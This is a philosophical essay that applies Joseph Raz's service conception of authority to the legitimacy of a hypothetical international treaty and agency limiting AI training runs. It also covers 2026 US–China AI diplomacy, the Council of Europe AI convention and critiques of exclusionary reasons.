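# Raz's service conception of authority and the legitimacy of AI treaties

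## What would it mean for an AI treaty to have authority over states?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022) proposed the service conception of authority, which holds that a person or body has legitimate authority over others when following its directives (its rules, orders and decisions) helps them act better on reasons they already have. His 2006 article *The Problem of Authority* asks how anyone with authority could justify demanding that other people subject their will to that authority. Raz developed the theory mainly with individual people and their governments in mind.

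States make demands on one another mostly through treaties, which are written agreements that international law treats as binding on the states that join them. Treaties restrict nuclear tests and ozone-destroying chemicals, and some people now want treaties to restrict dangerous AI, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could cause a catastrophe well beyond the country that built them. Such a treaty might be wise, popular and widely observed, and still leave each state morally free to drop it once it became inconvenient. To have authority, it would also need the standing to impose duties on states by telling them what to do, which philosophers call practical authority. That authority is legitimate when it is morally justified, so that the directives really bind.

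### An invented treaty

No treaty now in force puts the question sharply enough, so an invented one has to do the work. Imagine that thirty states have joined a treaty with these provisions:

- (a) No company or public laboratory in a member state may start a training run above a set amount of computing power without a licence. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working AI model, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models.
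- (b) An agency, on which every party has a seat, can change that limit by a two-thirds vote. The new limit binds all parties, including those that voted against it.
- (c) Every party must admit the agency's inspectors to its large data centres and must report serious AI incidents.

Three states matter most in what follows. The leading state has joined the treaty, and its developers have the most capable models. The follower has also joined. Its developers are some months behind and could overtake the leader if the leader slowed down and they did not. The holdout state can build dangerous AI and refuses to join.

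### Threat, advice, advantage and duty

Suppose the agency votes to halve the limit. The follower's largest laboratory has been preparing a run that the old limit allowed and the new limit forbids. The government orders the laboratory to cancel the run, and the laboratory does so. Someone who saw only the cancellation could explain it in four different ways.

Perhaps the leading state had made it known that it would cut off chip sales to any country that exceeded the limit. In that case, the follower gave in to a threat. Threats work by changing the consequences of an act, and a robber can make them as well as a government can. If the follower found another chip supplier or a way to hide the run, it would have no reason left to cancel it.

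Or perhaps the agency's scientists had published a study of what goes wrong in runs of that size, and the follower's own experts found it convincing. In that case the agency gave advice. Good advice changes what a government has reason to believe, and the government then weighs the new belief with everything else it knows. A state with better information may set the advice aside without wronging anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* makes this distinction in discussing the claim that international institutions know more than single states because they pool knowledge from many cultures. It doubts that superior knowledge alone could support a claim about what states must do, as opposed to what they should believe. The same doubt applies to an AI agency, whose strongest asset might well be its technical staff.

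A third explanation is self-interest. The follower may have calculated that its own people are safer if everybody keeps to the lower limit than in a race, and that this safety is worth cancelling one run. This gives the follower a real and often strong reason, but the reason is prudential and lasts only as long as the calculation gives the same result.

The last possibility is that the follower cancelled because the agency had decided the matter and the follower owed it obedience. Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, quotes Raz: "In exercising authority we impose on others duties they did not have before." Philosophers call such a duty content-independent because it comes from the source of the directive, whatever the other merits of complying. If the agency had cut the limit by a third instead of a half, the follower would have had a duty to keep to that figure for the same reason.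 The duty is defeasible, which means that weighty enough considerations on the other side can defeat it, so an order to do something monstrous would not bind merely because the right body had issued it.

Political scientists use a similar list. In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, a paper on why states should comply with international institutions, Scherz uses the political scientist Ian Hurd's division of motives for compliance into coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. Hurd's division leaves out advice, probably because a state that follows good advice looks from outside like a state pursuing its interests. For an AI treaty, advice should be listed separately because so much of the disagreement about AI risk is about facts.

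In practice the four come mixed, and a record of good behaviour does not separate them. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all the time. Sceptics such as Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner can accept most of that and reply that states would have behaved this way anyhow, for reasons of self-interest. So even perfect compliance with the example treaty would not prove that it had authority. Nor would the lack of a world police force prove that it had none. Raz imagined a society of angels, who would need no sanctions and would still have a use for law, because law would still guide what they did. Hart and Finnis, two other leading philosophers of law, agree with him that coercion is no part of the concept of law. (Weak enforcement may still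 matter in a different way, by making a treaty less useful to its members.)

A duty makes a practical difference when threat, advice and advantage no longer give the follower reason to comply. Suppose the follower's experts come to think the agency too cautious, the inspectors have a known blind spot, and one hidden run would put the follower ahead of the leading state. If the follower still ought to cancel the run because of the agency's vote, then the agency has authority over the follower.

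### Legal force, acceptance and the right to bind

People who call a treaty "legitimate" may mean that it is valid law, that governments and the public accept it, or that it has a moral right to be obeyed. A treaty can be legitimate in any one of these senses without being legitimate in the others.

Legal validity depends on procedure. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which regulates how states adopt, amend and interpret treaties and when treaties enter into force. Under Article 34, a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. The licensing rule in the example is therefore law for the leading state and the follower but not for the holdout. The agency's vote to halve the limit is law for all thirty members because the treaty they joined makes it so. Legal validity does not settle what anyone morally ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia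 of Philosophy, several philosophers argue that a state's consent to a treaty requiring human rights abuses would not bind it even presumptively.

An institution is legitimate in the sense of being accepted when the people and governments it addresses believe they ought to obey it, or when they largely comply with its rules. Researchers could measure acceptance with surveys and compliance records. Raz and others say that a body has de facto authority when it is generally followed, whether or not it deserves to be.

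This section concerns the moral sense, which differs from the others. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls legitimacy both a descriptive and a prescriptive idea. He illustrates the prescriptive side with the Gospel's instruction to give back to Caesar what is Caesar's, and observes that the instruction presupposes that Caesar is not a robber. An AI agency could fail this test while everyone still obeyed it. Suppose the leading state has secretly captured the agency and steers the limit to keep the follower permanently behind, with no gain in safety. The votes are lawful, the public trusts them, and the follower complies, but the follower has been deceived about its duties. In the opposite case, where an agency has excellent judgement but nobody heeds it, it is hard to call the agency an authority, at least where its value would lie in getting states to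 act together. A moral right to bind can therefore depend partly on acceptance without being the same thing.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has defended a less demanding standard. He argues that international law claims less authority over states than states claim over their citizens. It claims only that states have a moral reason to support its institutions and conform to its rules, not that they have a duty to obey whatever those institutions decide. On his view, the example treaty could be legitimate even if the outvoted follower had no obligation to treat the agency's figure as settled. This view is coherent, and perhaps realistic for much of international law, but it fits an AI limit less well. Each state's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint, and rivals can rely very little on a state that keeps to the limit only where it agrees with it. Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, held that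 genuine law is by its nature morally binding, at least presumptively, which leaves little difference between a law's validity and its legitimacy. Raz kept the two separate, and the rest of the argument depends on that separation, since otherwise ratification would settle whether a treaty is legitimate.

### The promise, the standard and the agency

If the example treaty does create moral duties, they could have more than one source.

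The most familiar source of obligation is a promise. The leading state signed the treaty and then ratified it, formally consenting to be bound. If it now starts an unlicensed run, it breaks its word to twenty-nine other states. One can see something wrong in that without believing in any authority above states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that treaties that bind only their parties may seem better modeled as promises or contracts than as rule.

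Raz's theory of promises helps to show what is special about authority. Murphy (2025) describes it as perhaps the prevalent view among contemporary philosophers. On this view, a promise binds because the person who makes it exercises a "normative power", which is the ability to change what people are morally required to do by an act intended to change it. Murphy himself prefers an account in the tradition of David Hume, on which the duty to keep promises derives from the good that the practice of promising does. On either view, the duty falls on the party that made the promise. The leading state knew what the licensing rule contained, could have refused it, and bound itself.

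Authority is also a normative power, and Scherz defines legitimate authority in those terms, but it is a power to change someone else's duties rather than one's own. A person who promises to be home by ten creates a duty for herself, whereas a parent who tells a child to be home by ten creates one for the child, whether or not the child agrees.

A second source of duty is the treaty's role as a shared standard. If the licensing limit had been in place for ten years, and governments, insurers and developers everywhere relied on it to separate ordinary AI development from the dangerous kind, the holdout might do wrong by ignoring it, even though it promised nothing. The case is stronger if a limit protects people only when nearly everyone observes the same one. International lawyers distinguish contract treaties, which settle mutual rights among the parties, from law-making treaties, which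 aim to create new rules for the world. The example treaty has features of both. According to Dworkin's principle of salience, once a significant number of states with a significant population have developed an agreed code of practice, other states have at least a prima facie duty to subscribe to it, provided that wider adoption would improve the legitimacy of the subscribing state and of the international order as a whole. He applied the principle to the United Nations Charter, the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court.

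Unlike the promise, an argument of this kind can apply to the holdout. But it fits awkwardly with authority in Raz's sense, because the duty comes from the existence of a practice on which much depends, and nobody has to have told the holdout to do anything. Similarly, drivers would have good reason to keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses even if no legislature had chosen it.

That leaves the agency's later decisions. When it halved the limit, twenty of the thirty parties voted in favour and ten, including the follower, voted against. The follower did not choose the new figure, argued against it, and could not have known it when it ratified the treaty. If it nevertheless has a duty to cancel the run, other states created that duty by deciding that the follower should have it. This makes the agency the treaty's clearest candidate for authority. Provision (c) contains a smaller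 candidate. The general duty to admit inspectors looks like an ordinary promise, but when an inspector asks to see a particular building that afternoon, the request is a directive that the treaty's text did not contain.

A defender of the promise model can reply that the follower, by agreeing to provision (b) when it joined, promised to accept whatever the agency decided, so the agency's "authority" is only its ability to hold the follower to that promise. This reply has a good deal of force. Members of the United Nations similarly accept that the Security Council can make decisions under Chapter VII of the Charter that bind them all. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Charter governs processes for making new rules, and that these processes operate after a state has given its initial consent. The promise also doesn't explain why the agency's competence matters. People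 can bind themselves to follow a coin toss, so if the follower's duty came from its promise alone, the agency's competence would hardly bear on it. On the service conception, competence matters a great deal, because the agency has authority over the follower only to the extent that following it improves what the follower does. Whether the follower's consent is also needed is a separate dispute.

Under provision (b) the leading state can lose a vote, and a real leading state would probably resist that. The five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto, so they never have to accept a decision they opposed at the time. For a state with a veto, each of the agency's decisions would resemble a fresh promise, and the agency would exercise authority only over the other states. An AI treaty that gave the leading state a veto might have authority over the follower but very little over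 the leading state, whose laboratories pose the greatest danger.

Raz did not discuss AI treaties, but his late work leaves room for an agency of this general type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of that work, he was sceptical of world government and suggested that relatively sovereign states subject to binding regulations from international organisations might be better than either a world government or a world of fully sovereign states.

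### AI diplomacy in December 2026

States have not come close to creating an agency whose votes would bind them. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have no binding agreement limiting frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. After a three-day summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which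 incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. The Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts quoted there valued the working-level contacts. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, and Trump said he meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI as it was.

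The tone had changed somewhat by 19 November, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish basic safety guardrails, just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work.

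The incident channel only loosely resembles the reporting duty in provision (c) of the example treaty, and it has no counterpart to the treaty's licensing rule or agency. Nobody in these arrangements can issue a directive to either government, so neither has one to obey. The two presidents have exchanged at most vague political promises.

A binding AI treaty exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states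 of the Council of Europe. Only the European Union, which is not a member state, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI is used, and does not limit the size of training runs.

A search found no published work that applies Raz's theory of authority to AI treaties. The closest title, *Treaty-Following AI*, examines whether developers could build AI agents that follow the text of treaties, and whether such agents would make agreements on advanced AI easier to reach. The relevant philosophy is about international institutions in general. Scherz applies a modified version of the service conception to states, and *The Legitimate Authority of International Courts and Its Limits* considers international courts as a possible challenge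 to Raz's theory. Work extending Raz to AI could face a recurring impasse in this literature. *Theories of normative legitimacy beyond the state* attributes the impasse to applying requirements that philosophers devised for a state's authority over its citizens to bodies with a quite different structure. Many who do so conclude that no international body could ever be legitimate in a robust sense, and they then either give up the concept or settle for very minimal requirements.

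## When does Raz think one party has authority over another?

Raz set out the service conception most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Twenty years later, in *The Problem of Authority*, he changed some parts and defended the rest, conceding that the account is thin and that many people found it implausible. Any application of the account to the example treaty is an inference from what he wrote.

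### Two problems about obedience

Raz separates a theoretical problem about authority from a moral one. The theoretical problem is how anyone can create a duty just by saying so. When a minister signs an order, the minister has only expressed a wish in an official form, yet other people supposedly have a new duty. Many human acts create duties for others by changing the facts. If someone falls into a canal, for example, passers-by have a duty to help. An authority, however, is supposed to create a duty just by declaring it.

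The moral problem is how it could be right for one person to submit to another's will, when adults have their own judgement and are responsible for how they use it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that authority necessarily conflicts with the duty to be morally autonomous, and so denied that states are legitimate. According to Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Raz replies to Wolff by accepting that autonomy has the moral importance Wolff gives it and arguing that authority is compatible with it.

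Raz's answer to both problems starts from background reasons, the reasons that apply to people before anyone tells them what to do. Suppose that people would act better on those reasons if they followed someone's instructions. The force of the instructions then comes from reasons that already applied, so it isn't mysterious. The moral problem also becomes easier. Raz thinks that the main point of having one's own judgement is to do what reason requires, and people often do this indirectly, by taking advice, committing themselves in advance, or relying on automatic devices. A person who follows an authority for good reason has used her judgement to decide whom to follow.

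Gur doubts that this fully removes the tension. He argues that even if Raz defeats the anarchist, he does so by letting one aspect of autonomy override another. This seems right, because a government that thinks hard about who should set AI limits and then defers to an agency uses its own judgement to make that choice, but gives up using it on each later limit.

### The arbitrator and the dependence thesis

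Raz's main example is an arbitrator. For example, two neighbours who cannot agree which of them should pay for a collapsed wall might refer the dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision. The decision gives them a new reason to act, but the arbitrator is supposed to reach it by weighing reasons that already applied to the neighbours, such as whose tree damaged the wall. An arbitrator who decided on other grounds, such as which neighbour was more charming, would have done the job badly.

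Raz generalises from this case to the dependence thesis, which Hershovitz (2003) quotes in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. The thesis is that directives "should be based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects" and which bear on what the subjects do in the circumstances at hand.

The thesis is about how authorities ought to decide, and Raz knew that they often decide differently. The thesis also does not restrict authorities to serving their subjects' interests. An officer can properly order soldiers into danger because soldiers have reasons to defend their country that have nothing to do with their own safety. Similarly, an AI agency could base a directive on a state's reasons not to harm people abroad, if the state has such reasons.

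An authority can respect the dependence thesis and still change what people must do, because background reasons often leave a range of acceptable choices. For example, there may be good reasons to raise money by taxation that do not settle whether the rate should be 30 or 31 per cent. A legislature that picks 31 respects the thesis, yet taxpayers must now pay a rate they were not already required to pay. Similarly, there might be safety reasons to lower the limit on training runs that do not favour cutting it by a half over cutting it by a third.

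### The normal justification thesis

The dependence thesis covers how an authority should behave, but not who has authority. Raz addresses that with the normal justification thesis. In the 1986 version, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would likely comply better with the reasons that apply to him if he accepted the first person's directives as binding and tried to follow them than if he tried to follow those reasons directly.

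Hershovitz proposes a small correction to the 1986 wording, changing "complying" with reasons to "conforming" to them. In Raz's vocabulary, a person complies with a reason by acting for that reason, and conforms to it by doing what it requires, whatever the motive. A patient who takes the right pill only because the doctor said so conforms to the medical reasons without complying with them. Following a directive can achieve conformity at most, and the 2006 version of the thesis uses that term.

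Drug safety is an easy case, because people have strong reasons not to take drugs that will harm them and hardly any of them can test a drug themselves. A regulator with laboratories and trial data can judge safety much better, so most people conform better to their own reasons by following its rules. But Raz notes that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs. Someone who has lived beside a river all her life may likewise not be subject to the government's authority over how to navigate it. Authority is therefore piecemeal, in that the same rule can bind one person and not another, and a government can have authority over a person on some matters but not others.

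An authority can pass the test for reasons other than superior knowledge. Hershovitz imagines a doctor, Dave, who is ill and knows slightly more about his illness than his colleague Eboo does. Dave may still do better by following Eboo's orders, because his emotional involvement could bias his judgement. Raz's list of typical justifications also includes a steadier will, less bias, and relief from the burden and anxiety of deciding everything for oneself. Coordination is another justification. A legislature needs no special insight to decide which side of the road people should drive on, and its rule helps them because other drivers follow it too.

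The test compares how well people would do by *trying* to follow the directives with how well they would do without them. An agency might issue wise rules that are so complicated that governments would constantly misapply them. If those governments would do better with cruder rules of their own, the agency would have no authority over them. A mediocre agency, however, could have authority over a government that would do even worse without it.

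The thesis sets no requirement about who chose the authority or whether it listened to anyone. Raz calls this justification the "normal" one because he allows that authority can be justified in other ways. He also gives consent a role, though a smaller one than many people expect. Hershovitz argues that the thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. His objection matters for the example treaty because its agency decides by vote, and under the normal justification thesis the vote matters only to the extent that it makes the agency's decisions better or easier to follow.

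### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Some people would marry more happily if a good matchmaker chose their spouse, but it doesn't follow that they have a duty to marry whomever the matchmaker names.

Raz's second requirement, the independence condition, is that a directive binds only on matters where conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself, unaided by authority. In 1986 Raz treated the value of running one's own life as something that the case for an authority would have to outweigh, but in 2006 he made it a separate condition alongside the normal justification thesis. Drug safety rules meet the condition easily, since there is little value in deciding personally whether a pill contains poison. The size of the stakes does not settle whether a matter meets it, because a bad marriage can do more damage than a bad pill, yet it matters more that people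 choose their own spouses. Applying the condition to states takes a separate argument, because a state's independence may not have the same kind of value as a person's.

Raz adds a knowability condition. A body has authority over people only if they could find out, through inquiry they could reasonably be expected to make, that it meets the other conditions. So even a perfectly reliable oracle would have no authority if nobody could tell that it was reliable.

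### What a binding directive replaces

Suppose the arbitrator has ruled against one of the neighbours, who still thinks the evidence about the tree favoured her. If the ruling were just one more reason, she could weigh it against the evidence and perhaps refuse to pay. Raz thinks this would defeat the purpose of arbitration, because the arbitrator was supposed to weigh that evidence and the ruling now replaces it. Raz compares this to the legal doctrine of *res judicata*, under which the parties cannot rely on their original claim again once a court has given a binding judgment.

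Raz's pre-emption thesis holds that an authority's demand for an action is a reason that "is not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but should exclude some of them and take their place. Part of the argument for it is that adding the demand to those reasons would count some of them twice. When an agency sets a limit on AI training runs, for example, it is supposed to consider how much each party would lose by cancelling its planned runs. If a party then weighs its own loss against the agency's decision, it counts that loss a second time.

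Pre-emption rests on the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Raz introduced it in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and called it that book's "central new idea concerning practical reason". Hershovitz illustrates it with a commissioner of Major League Baseball who is a fan of the Milwaukee Brewers. As a fan, the commissioner has a reason to support the team in all sorts of ways, but the office provides a reason not to act on that loyalty when performing official duties. The commissioner can remain just as loyal, and stronger loyalty would not make favouritism any more acceptable.

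A legitimate order gives someone both an ordinary reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain other considerations. Raz calls this combination a protected reason. A request gives only the ordinary reason. Someone who asks a friend for help with heavy shopping expects the friend to weigh the request against whatever else they have to do that afternoon, whereas an officer does not expect a soldier to weigh an order this way.

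Exclusion bars people only from acting on the excluded reasons. They can still think about those reasons and argue about them in public. The outvoted follower could publish its objections to the new limit and campaign for another vote while keeping its laboratory within the limit. Exclusion also covers only the considerations that the authority was meant to weigh. Raz accepts that a disputant may ignore an arbitrator's ruling if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk during the hearing, or if important new evidence has emerged since.

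It is less clear whether a directive also excludes reasons in favour of what it requires. Hershovitz takes Raz to exclude reasons on both sides, if the authority could have based its decision on them. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, describes directives as excluding only reasons against the required act, which is closer to Raz's position in 2006. The narrower version is more plausible, since a government does not misuse an agency's directive to cancel a training run by complying partly because it thinks the run is dangerous.

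### Why a mistaken directive can still bind

Raz thinks the losing neighbour usually has to pay even if the arbitrator was wrong. If only correct directives were binding, everyone would first have to work out the correct answer, and anyone who had done that would not need the directive.

A numerical case makes this more precise. Suppose that an AI agency and a state each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed training run is safe enough to license. The agency is right 80% of the time and the state 60%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On average the results come out as follows:

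| | State right | State wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency right** | 48 | 32 |
| **Agency wrong** | 12 | 8 |

The state and the agency disagree on 44 questions, and the agency is right on 32 of those. The state gets 80 answers right if it always follows the agency and 60 if it always follows its own judgement.

A state that compromises by deferring to the agency in a random half of their disagreements, and overriding it in the other half, gets 70 answers right. These are the 48 on which both are right, 16 of the 32 that only the agency gets right, and 6 of the 12 that only the state gets right. If it overrides the agency in only a random tenth of the disagreements, it gets 78, still fewer than the 80 it would get by always deferring. Independence affects only how often the two disagree, not these totals. If their errors tended to coincide, overriding in half of the disagreements would still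 give 70, the average of 80 and 60.

*The Morality of Freedom* makes the same argument without numbers. Raz imagines someone who always forms her own view first, then gives the authority's view extra weight because the authority knows better. When the extra weight changes her mind, her error rate falls to the authority's, but when she still follows her own view, it stays at its old, higher level. She can therefore match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace hers completely.

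The state's 60% has to be its record after reading everything the agency publishes, since otherwise the comparison shows only that the state should read more. The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency could be right 80 times out of 100 and still be a poor guide if its 20 mistakes included the run that caused a catastrophe. Raz's test concerns how well people conform to their reasons, and some reasons are much weightier than others.

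### The state that can spot the agency's mistakes

A state would override an agency when its own experts thought they had found an error, and this could improve its record. Suppose the experts correctly identify 6 of the 12 cases in which the state is right and the agency wrong, and raise a false alarm in only 4 of the 32 cases in which the agency is right and the state wrong. If the state overrides the agency in those ten cases and defers in all the others, it gets 82 answers right, two more than if it always obeyed. By Raz's own standard of conformity to reasons, selective disobedience seems better than constant obedience.

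How demanding this is depends on how often the experts object to correct decisions. Because the disagreements contain 32 correct agency decisions and only 12 errors, the experts must be more than two and two-thirds times as likely to object to an error as to a correct decision. If they caught the same 6 errors but objected to 10 correct decisions, the state would drop to 76. A government whose laboratories want larger runs may well find errors mainly in the decisions that cost those laboratories money.

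Still, some governments might meet the standard on some questions, and Raz has a possible reply. He distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones with the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. Because people can notice a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning, directives could lose their force when they are clearly wrong and still save people the work of deciding everything afresh. Raz left open whether legitimate authority has this limit, and Hershovitz reports the point cautiously, writing that clearly mistaken orders "may fail to exclude reasons at all". If the agency accidentally left several zeros off its limit and so banned the training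 of spam filters, governments could presumably ignore that limit.

Raz can also reply that the agency's authority never covered the questions on which the state does better. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions are technical, and that the agency gets 54 of them right and the state 30. The other 40 concern effects on the state's own economy, of which the agency gets 26 right and the state 30. The totals are still 80 for the agency and 60 for the state, but a state that follows the agency only on technical questions gets 84 right. On Raz's test, roughly, authority extends over a whole domain if following it improves conformity there overall and the subject cannot identify a part of the domain where it does not. Here the state can identify such a part, so the agency has authority over the state only on technical questions.

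These replies answer the objection by giving up some of the agency's authority. Raz's case for deference remains strong when a state feels sure that the agency is wrong but has no good record of being right when it feels sure. Governments are probably often in that position. But if a state really can identify the agency's individual errors, the argument from reliability gives it no reason to defer in those cases.

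### Are exclusionary reasons needed?

Raz's critics have attacked exclusionary reasons for decades, and two of the more recent attacks bear directly on what a treaty agency could do. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma 2024) argues that these reasons do nothing that ordinary weighing of reasons could not do. It discusses one of the cases Raz used to introduce the idea, in which Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment offer. She turns it down because she is too exhausted and upset to trust her judgment of its merits. Raz describes her as having a reason not to act on the merits. Himma replies that she has ordinary reasons not to make complicated decisions when she is tired, and that those reasons outweigh the reasons to go ahead.

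Another of Raz's characters, Jeremy, is a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend offers weighty reasons to disobey, and Jeremy answers that orders are orders, even if they are wrong. Himma thinks Jeremy could reach the same result by treating an order as a very heavy reason that only something exceptional, such as the need to prevent gross injustice, could outweigh. Himma thinks this fits our ideas about orders better, since even American military law does not require soldiers to obey every order. The examples show that people can think in exclusionary terms without contradicting themselves, but they don't show that people ever have to think that way.

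The 80/60 case gives Himma some support. Whenever the agency and the state disagree, the odds are 8 to 3 that the agency is right. A state that treated the agency's decision as evidence, and weighed it correctly, would therefore follow the agency every time without excluding any reasons. Exclusion is most useful to a state that cannot be trusted to weigh the evidence correctly, perhaps because it overestimates the profits from its own training run. Himma could reply, as he does about Ann, that a known tendency to misjudge is only an ordinary reason for caution.

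The two accounts do differ when the reward for disobedience grows. A large enough reward can outweigh any heavy reason, but a reward that has been excluded as a reason should have no effect, however large it becomes. If larger training runs became more and more profitable, the profit could eventually outweigh an agency's decisions if those decisions were merely heavy reasons, even if the agency had made no mistakes. But Himma argues that moral reasons defeat self-interest without exclusion, and that an offer of a trillion dollars would not make it permissible to torture someone for ten seconds. His argument helps the agency only if its decisions create moral reasons.

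Complete exclusion also has a drawback. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* defends the view that weightier reasons can defeat a legitimate directive even when the directive excludes them, and rejects Raz's general rule for such conflicts. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons*, had already argued that reasons about other reasons need not separate a decision from its underlying values as sharply as Raz supposed. On this kind of view, the agency's directive would stop the follower from acting on ordinary commercial or strategic advantage, but an extremely weighty reason could still defeat it. This position is sensible, though it brings back some of the weighing that pre-emption was supposed to avoid.

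The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who argued with Raz about exclusionary reasons from 1984 onwards, contends in *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) that Raz used the term for quite different things. Orders and promises are commonly thought to change what people have reason to do, but expert advice changes only what they have reason to believe. Moore argues that advice therefore cannot exclude a reason for action. Raz wrote in 1975 that an expert's advice could be an exclusionary reason, though he apparently changed his mind later.

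Moore's distinction exposes a weakness in the 80/60 case as an argument for authority. The numbers would be the same if the agency had no power to decide anything and only published its opinions. The case therefore shows only that the agency's decision is good evidence of what the state already ought to do, whereas practical authority would have to change what the state ought to do. Traffic law is a better example for Raz, because there was no correct side of the road for an adviser to know about until the legislature chose one.

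## What reasons do states already have that an AI treaty could serve?

Raz's theory covers states only if they have background reasons for an authority to serve. A state has no body to protect or life to lead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it lacks the basic moral status of a human being, although diplomats talk as if states do have such reasons. Besson (2009), in *The Authority of International Law*, notes that H. L. A. Hart saw the difficulty but set it aside, saying that the question of whose motives, thoughts and feelings to attribute to a state "need not detain us here".

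An AI treaty makes the question harder to ignore. When the agency tells the follower to cancel its training run, the relevant reasons might be those of the president, the laboratory, the citizens or the nation as a whole, and these can conflict.

### Three pictures of the state

Scherz distinguishes self-regarding reasons, which are based on an act's value and effects for the agent, from other-regarding reasons, which are based on its effects on others. Someone can have both kinds of reason for the same act, such as buying a cake to eat some of it and to share it with a friend. With a state, it is less clear who counts as "others". The answer depends on what a state is, and Scherz considers three views of that.

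A state might be an institution whose purpose is to serve its citizens, much as a trust serves its beneficiaries. Its reasons then come from theirs, but it remains distinct from them, so one can always ask whether it serves them well. On this view, even a government's reasons to protect its own citizens are other-regarding. For example, if a failed training run could shut down hospitals across the follower's territory, the follower has an other-regarding reason to prevent it.

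A state might instead be just its citizens taken together, in which case its reasons would include those its citizens have towards each other and towards people abroad. Scherz holds that people owe everyone respect as equals, although the existence of separate states may change how they should show it. A citizen of the follower state who has a duty not to expose a stranger abroad to a serious risk of death still has that duty when acting through a government.

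On the third picture, a state embodies a people with its own will and interests. The people's reasons for looking after its economy are self-regarding, like a person's reasons for looking after her savings. Only foreigners count as others, because individual citizens are parts of the agent. Scherz finds this picture too simple, since it hides conflicts within a people and assumes that the relevant people is always the one organised as a state, which many indigenous peoples would dispute. Scherz also holds that a people's autonomy does not exist apart from the autonomy of its members. A state therefore has far fewer purely self-regarding reasons than a person has.

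All three pictures give the follower other-regarding reasons not to endanger foreigners. They disagree about its reasons to protect its own population.

### Looking behind the state

Besson (2009), a scholar of international law, treats the individual as the ultimate subject of that law's authority. Besson calls this approach "lifting the state veil", which echoes the practice in company law of looking past a company to the people who own it. The article also revises Raz's theory to give coordination a larger role.

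Besson (2011) sets out the argument most clearly, in *Sovereignty, International Law and Democracy*, a reply to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Besson objects to lawyers' traditional comparison of a state that signs a treaty to a person who signs a contract, because a person's autonomy matters in itself, whereas a state's autonomy matters only because of the autonomy of the people who make it up. Those people also bear the burden of a treaty duty, which either uses up national resources or requires domestic laws that restrict what individuals may do. In the example, the agency addresses the follower's government, but engineers lose their project, taxpayers fund the inspections, and patients may wait longer for a drug that the new model would have helped to find. These people are the ones who need a justification, so it is not enough to satisfy their government.

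Raz's own writing gives this approach some support. Scherz quotes his remark in *The Morality of Freedom* that public authority ultimately rests on "the moral duty which individuals owe their fellow humans".

States still matter in this account, however, because their duties can differ in content from those of their citizens. Besson gives the example of genocide, where a state's obligation to prevent the crime differs from an individual's. Similarly, an ordinary citizen of the follower can't license a training run or inspect a data centre, so the citizens' reasons not to endanger strangers become reasons for their government to regulate laboratories. Besson also criticises Waldron for considering only individuals, because sovereignty protects a people's ability to run its affairs together, which its members can't have individually.

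In a passage that Scherz quotes, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas argues that each state has reason to respect other peoples' ability to govern themselves, and to help them do so. He uses this point against a possible abuse of Raz's theory. Because authority is piecemeal on that theory, a powerful state could claim that a rule binds everyone else but not itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of arguing that the United States should be free of the usual limits on using force so that it can use its immense capabilities to further justice. Tasioulas replies that it is difficult to see how states could respect other peoples' self-determination without a network of universally binding norms.

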